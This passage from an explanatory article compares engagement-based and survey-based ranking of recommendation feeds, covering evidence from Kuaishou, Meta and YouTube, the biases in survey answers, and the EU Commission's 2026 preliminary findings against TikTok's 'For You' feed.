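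| Kuaishou, first setting | +0.9% | −0.7% | Watch time +0.6% |
| Kuaishou, second setting | +0.5% | −1.1% | Watch time +0.5% |

Satisfaction and use rose together in all three cases. In terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, either these feeds were still in the range where better content also means longer sessions, or the survey helped find videos that improved both satisfaction and use. None of these companies seems to have given the survey so much weight that watch time began to fall, so the results don't show what would happen in that case.

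The improvement in survey answers is also partly to be expected, because each system learned from the same question that the company then used to judge it. Sharing on Kuaishou rose by about 2% in both settings, which is more independent evidence. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention. Meta now reports that it does, without giving a figure, and Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

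### Who answers, and about what

At Kuaishou, fewer than one view in 10,000 produces a questionnaire answer, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all views come from heavy users, who are satisfied 80% of the time and answer 4% of questionnaires. The other half come from light users, who are satisfied 40% of the time and answer 1%. The true satisfaction rate is 60%, but the rate among the answers is 72%, because heavy users give four out of five answers.

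Platforms can correct for this by counting each light user's answer four times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. Meta weights its survey answers in a similar way. But the correction works only for differences that the platform has recorded. If annoyed people ignore surveys more often than contented people with the same habits, the estimate will still be too high.

When the question appears also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for at least 7 seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects real viewing. This excludes people who leave immediately, who are the ones clickbait disappoints most. Of thumbnail A's 100 clickers, 75 were disappointed. If 40 of those 75 left within 7 seconds, the questionnaire could reach only the remaining 60 clickers, of whom 25 were satisfied. A would appear to satisfy 42% of its clickers instead of 25%.

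Wording can change the answers as well. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different responses. People also tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes good videos hard to tell from excellent ones. YouTube once tried to solve this with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three other positive ratings in between.

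Viewers can also use surveys to make a point. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, describe coordinated campaigns of dislikes and negative survey responses, as well as loyal fans who give glowing answers whatever their favourite star uploads. A channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos. High satisfaction among a video's own audience doesn't show that other people would be satisfied, or that the video is accurate. YouTube demotes flat-earth videos even if their viewers say they are very satisfied.

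Finally, a survey about one video records a judgement made within seconds. Kuaishou's team chose this deliberately to measure the immediate experience, but someone can be satisfied with each of 60 short videos and still regret the hour spent watching them.

Despite these problems, researchers increasingly judge behaviour against survey answers. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), for example, uses questionnaire answers as an approximate "ground-truth" to measure the bias in predicted actions on short videos. Survey answers probably reflect satisfaction better than watch time does, but a recommender that matched them perfectly would also reproduce their biases.

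### The case for trusting behaviour

One reason to prefer behaviour to survey answers is that it takes time. Someone who watches a documentary has spent an hour on it, whereas anyone can quickly say they like documentaries because it sounds good. Behavioural data also covers nearly everyone, including people who never answer surveys.

Some evidence suggests that common survey questions add little to behavioural data when predicting whether people will return. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The study started with a model that used people's past and same-day behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day, then added the answer to one question about one video.

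| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus how well it matched their interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how likely they were to return for more like it | 83.0% |

Asking people whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference. The third question helped a lot, so people know something about their future behaviour that the logs don't contain. It was especially useful for people with little history on the platform.

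Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict answers to the third question and used it to raise or lower videos in the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Their survey also appeared on skipped videos, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's method.

These results support using behaviour to predict later behaviour, but they don't show that it is a better measure of what people want. Someone who regrets an evening of videos may well return the next day, in which case their answer to a question about regret would be accurate but useless for predicting retention. The results are also consistent with Meta's success with its interest survey on Reels. One answer about one video may do little to predict whether someone returns tomorrow, but a whole feed of better-matched videos could still make them more likely to return.

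Staying with an engagement-ranked feed is weak evidence of preferring it, because few people change any setting. Defenders of engagement ranking can cite Twitter, where only between 1% and 10% of users switched to a chronological feed when they could. But Meta found that defaults strongly affect such choices: 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

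The strongest argument for using behaviour may be that stated preferences also have faults. In the Twitter study, stated preferences favoured the reader's political side, and on YouTube, some people are pleased by misinformation. But these are reasons to be cautious about any ranking that simply gives people what they want, whether it relies on their clicks or their answers.

### Effects on well-being are hard to detect

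Experiments have mostly failed to find that changes to engagement ranking affect how people feel about their lives, although one might expect such effects if the ranking gave people much less than they wanted. Cunningham and colleagues report that large changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but well-being didn't change.

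Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If a change lowered well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in ten and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.03.

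Ranking experiments also can't show how using a platform compares with not using it, because everyone in them keeps using it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people gave up social media for a time and were, on the whole, no less happy, with some happier. That is hard to explain if the hours people normally spend there are a good measure of value.

### European regulators object to the signal itself

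In 2026, the choice of reward signal became a legal question in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's "highly personalised recommender system" among its addictive features (European Commission, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

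In July, the European Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors. The third set, on 6 November, dealt only with the recommender. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed shows. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults TikTok for assessing this risk inadequately and doing too little about it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

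*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The Commission also found that TikTok's existing controls for this don't work well, since pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Officials told reporters that no regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before.

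The investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They argue that such videos can be harmless individually but still do damage when someone watches hundreds of them. If that is right, a survey about single videos would also miss the problem, since each video might get a good rating. A platform would also need to ask users about whole sessions, or limit repetition directly.

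The Commission's evidence includes internal TikTok documents and an analysis of about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, the fine could reach 6% of the company's annual worldwide revenue.

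In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A single case can't establish what the feed caused. Long experiments give the best evidence about ranking, but as this case shows, they require some users to go without the safer version.

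The EU's rules for children are moving in the same direction as the TikTok case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, describes the EU's guidelines on protecting minors as the first regulatory framework to separate implicit signals, such as clicks and scrolling, from explicit ones, such as chosen preferences and survey answers. Members of the European Parliament want to go further and ban engagement-based recommendations for minors, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

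The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Depending on how regulators interpret "solely", a platform might comply by adding predicted survey answers to its value model with a weight so small that they hardly changed the order of the videos. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a stricter standard for the existing guidelines, one that would require recommenders to serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking" preferences. Likes and saves count as engagement under this standard, so a blend of them would not be enough.
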